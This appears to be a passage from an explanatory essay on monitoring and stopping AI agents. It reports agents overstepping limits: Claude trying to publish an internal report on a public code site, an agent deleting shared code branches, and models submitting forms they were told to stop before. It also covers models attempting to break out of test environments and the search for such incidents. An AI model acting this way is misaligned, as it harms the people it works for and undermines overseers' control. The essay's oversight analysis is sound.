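No one received an alert during the January test. Another company's disclosure prompted the first search, and a request for transcripts showed that this search was incomplete. A complete activity record made the discovery possible but didn't prompt anyone to look. With 481 million transcripts, people also have to delegate most of the search to an AI and need some way to check its work.

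Anthropic's September search did not lead it to report the false tip, which it discovered 19 days after publishing the result. The discovery doesn't contradict that result, because the company had been looking for something much worse. What "we found nothing else" rules out depends on what the search was looking for.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company has since built that works during a test instead of afterwards. When a model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

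Auto mode does something similar in everyday work. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do, which alerted the user before any harm occurred. Anthropic chose this example to promote auto mode. Its earlier article also lists failures from an internal log, including one in which an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction from Anthropic staff.

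### Stops that depend on the agent

In Philadelphia, people could stop the agent but didn't see what it was doing. In other cases, people can see what an agent is doing but can't stop it. *Search Engine Journal* describes another test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. In a separate case, an unreleased model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form.

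Each time, someone had planned a safeguard, but it worked only if the agent knew where it was. A person watching the first test would have seen the agent filling in a form as intended until it was too late, and even a perfect view of the screen would not have let them stop the submission.

A dependable stop therefore has to work without the agent's cooperation, for example by cutting off its access to the form. Asking the agent to stop is less dependable, because a reply like Team Agent's "Sure" doesn't show that anything has changed. Suppose Hannah sees the invoicing team's agent doing something wrong at eleven at night, and only Ruth can suspend its account. If Ruth is asleep or on a train, Hannah can write "stop" in the chat, but she can't be sure the agent will stop.

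### Why incidents don't give a rate

Four intrusions in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this is not a useful rate because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to break into an outside system. A useful rate would require the number of tasks in which an agent had that opportunity. The PhillyVoice article instead starts with a rate and calculates a count. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 goes wrong, they make 100 mistakes a day. This shows why rare errors matter, but the one in 10,000 rate is an assumption.

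Published incidents come from organisations that kept records, searched them and disclosed what they found. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, or may never have looked. Anthropic, which searched its records and disclosed incidents, looks worse than a competitor that did neither, and this gives companies a reason not to search.

How quickly people find an error depends partly on how much of the record they read. Suppose the invoicing team's agent makes the same kind of mistake once a week, and Ruth has time on Fridays to read the records of one task in ten, chosen at random. She has a 10% chance of seeing each mistake, so on average it takes her ten weeks to find the first. If the agent makes the mistake only once, she has a 90% chance of missing it. She would do better to start with the records of tasks whose results reached someone outside the team, and then choose at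 random from the rest.
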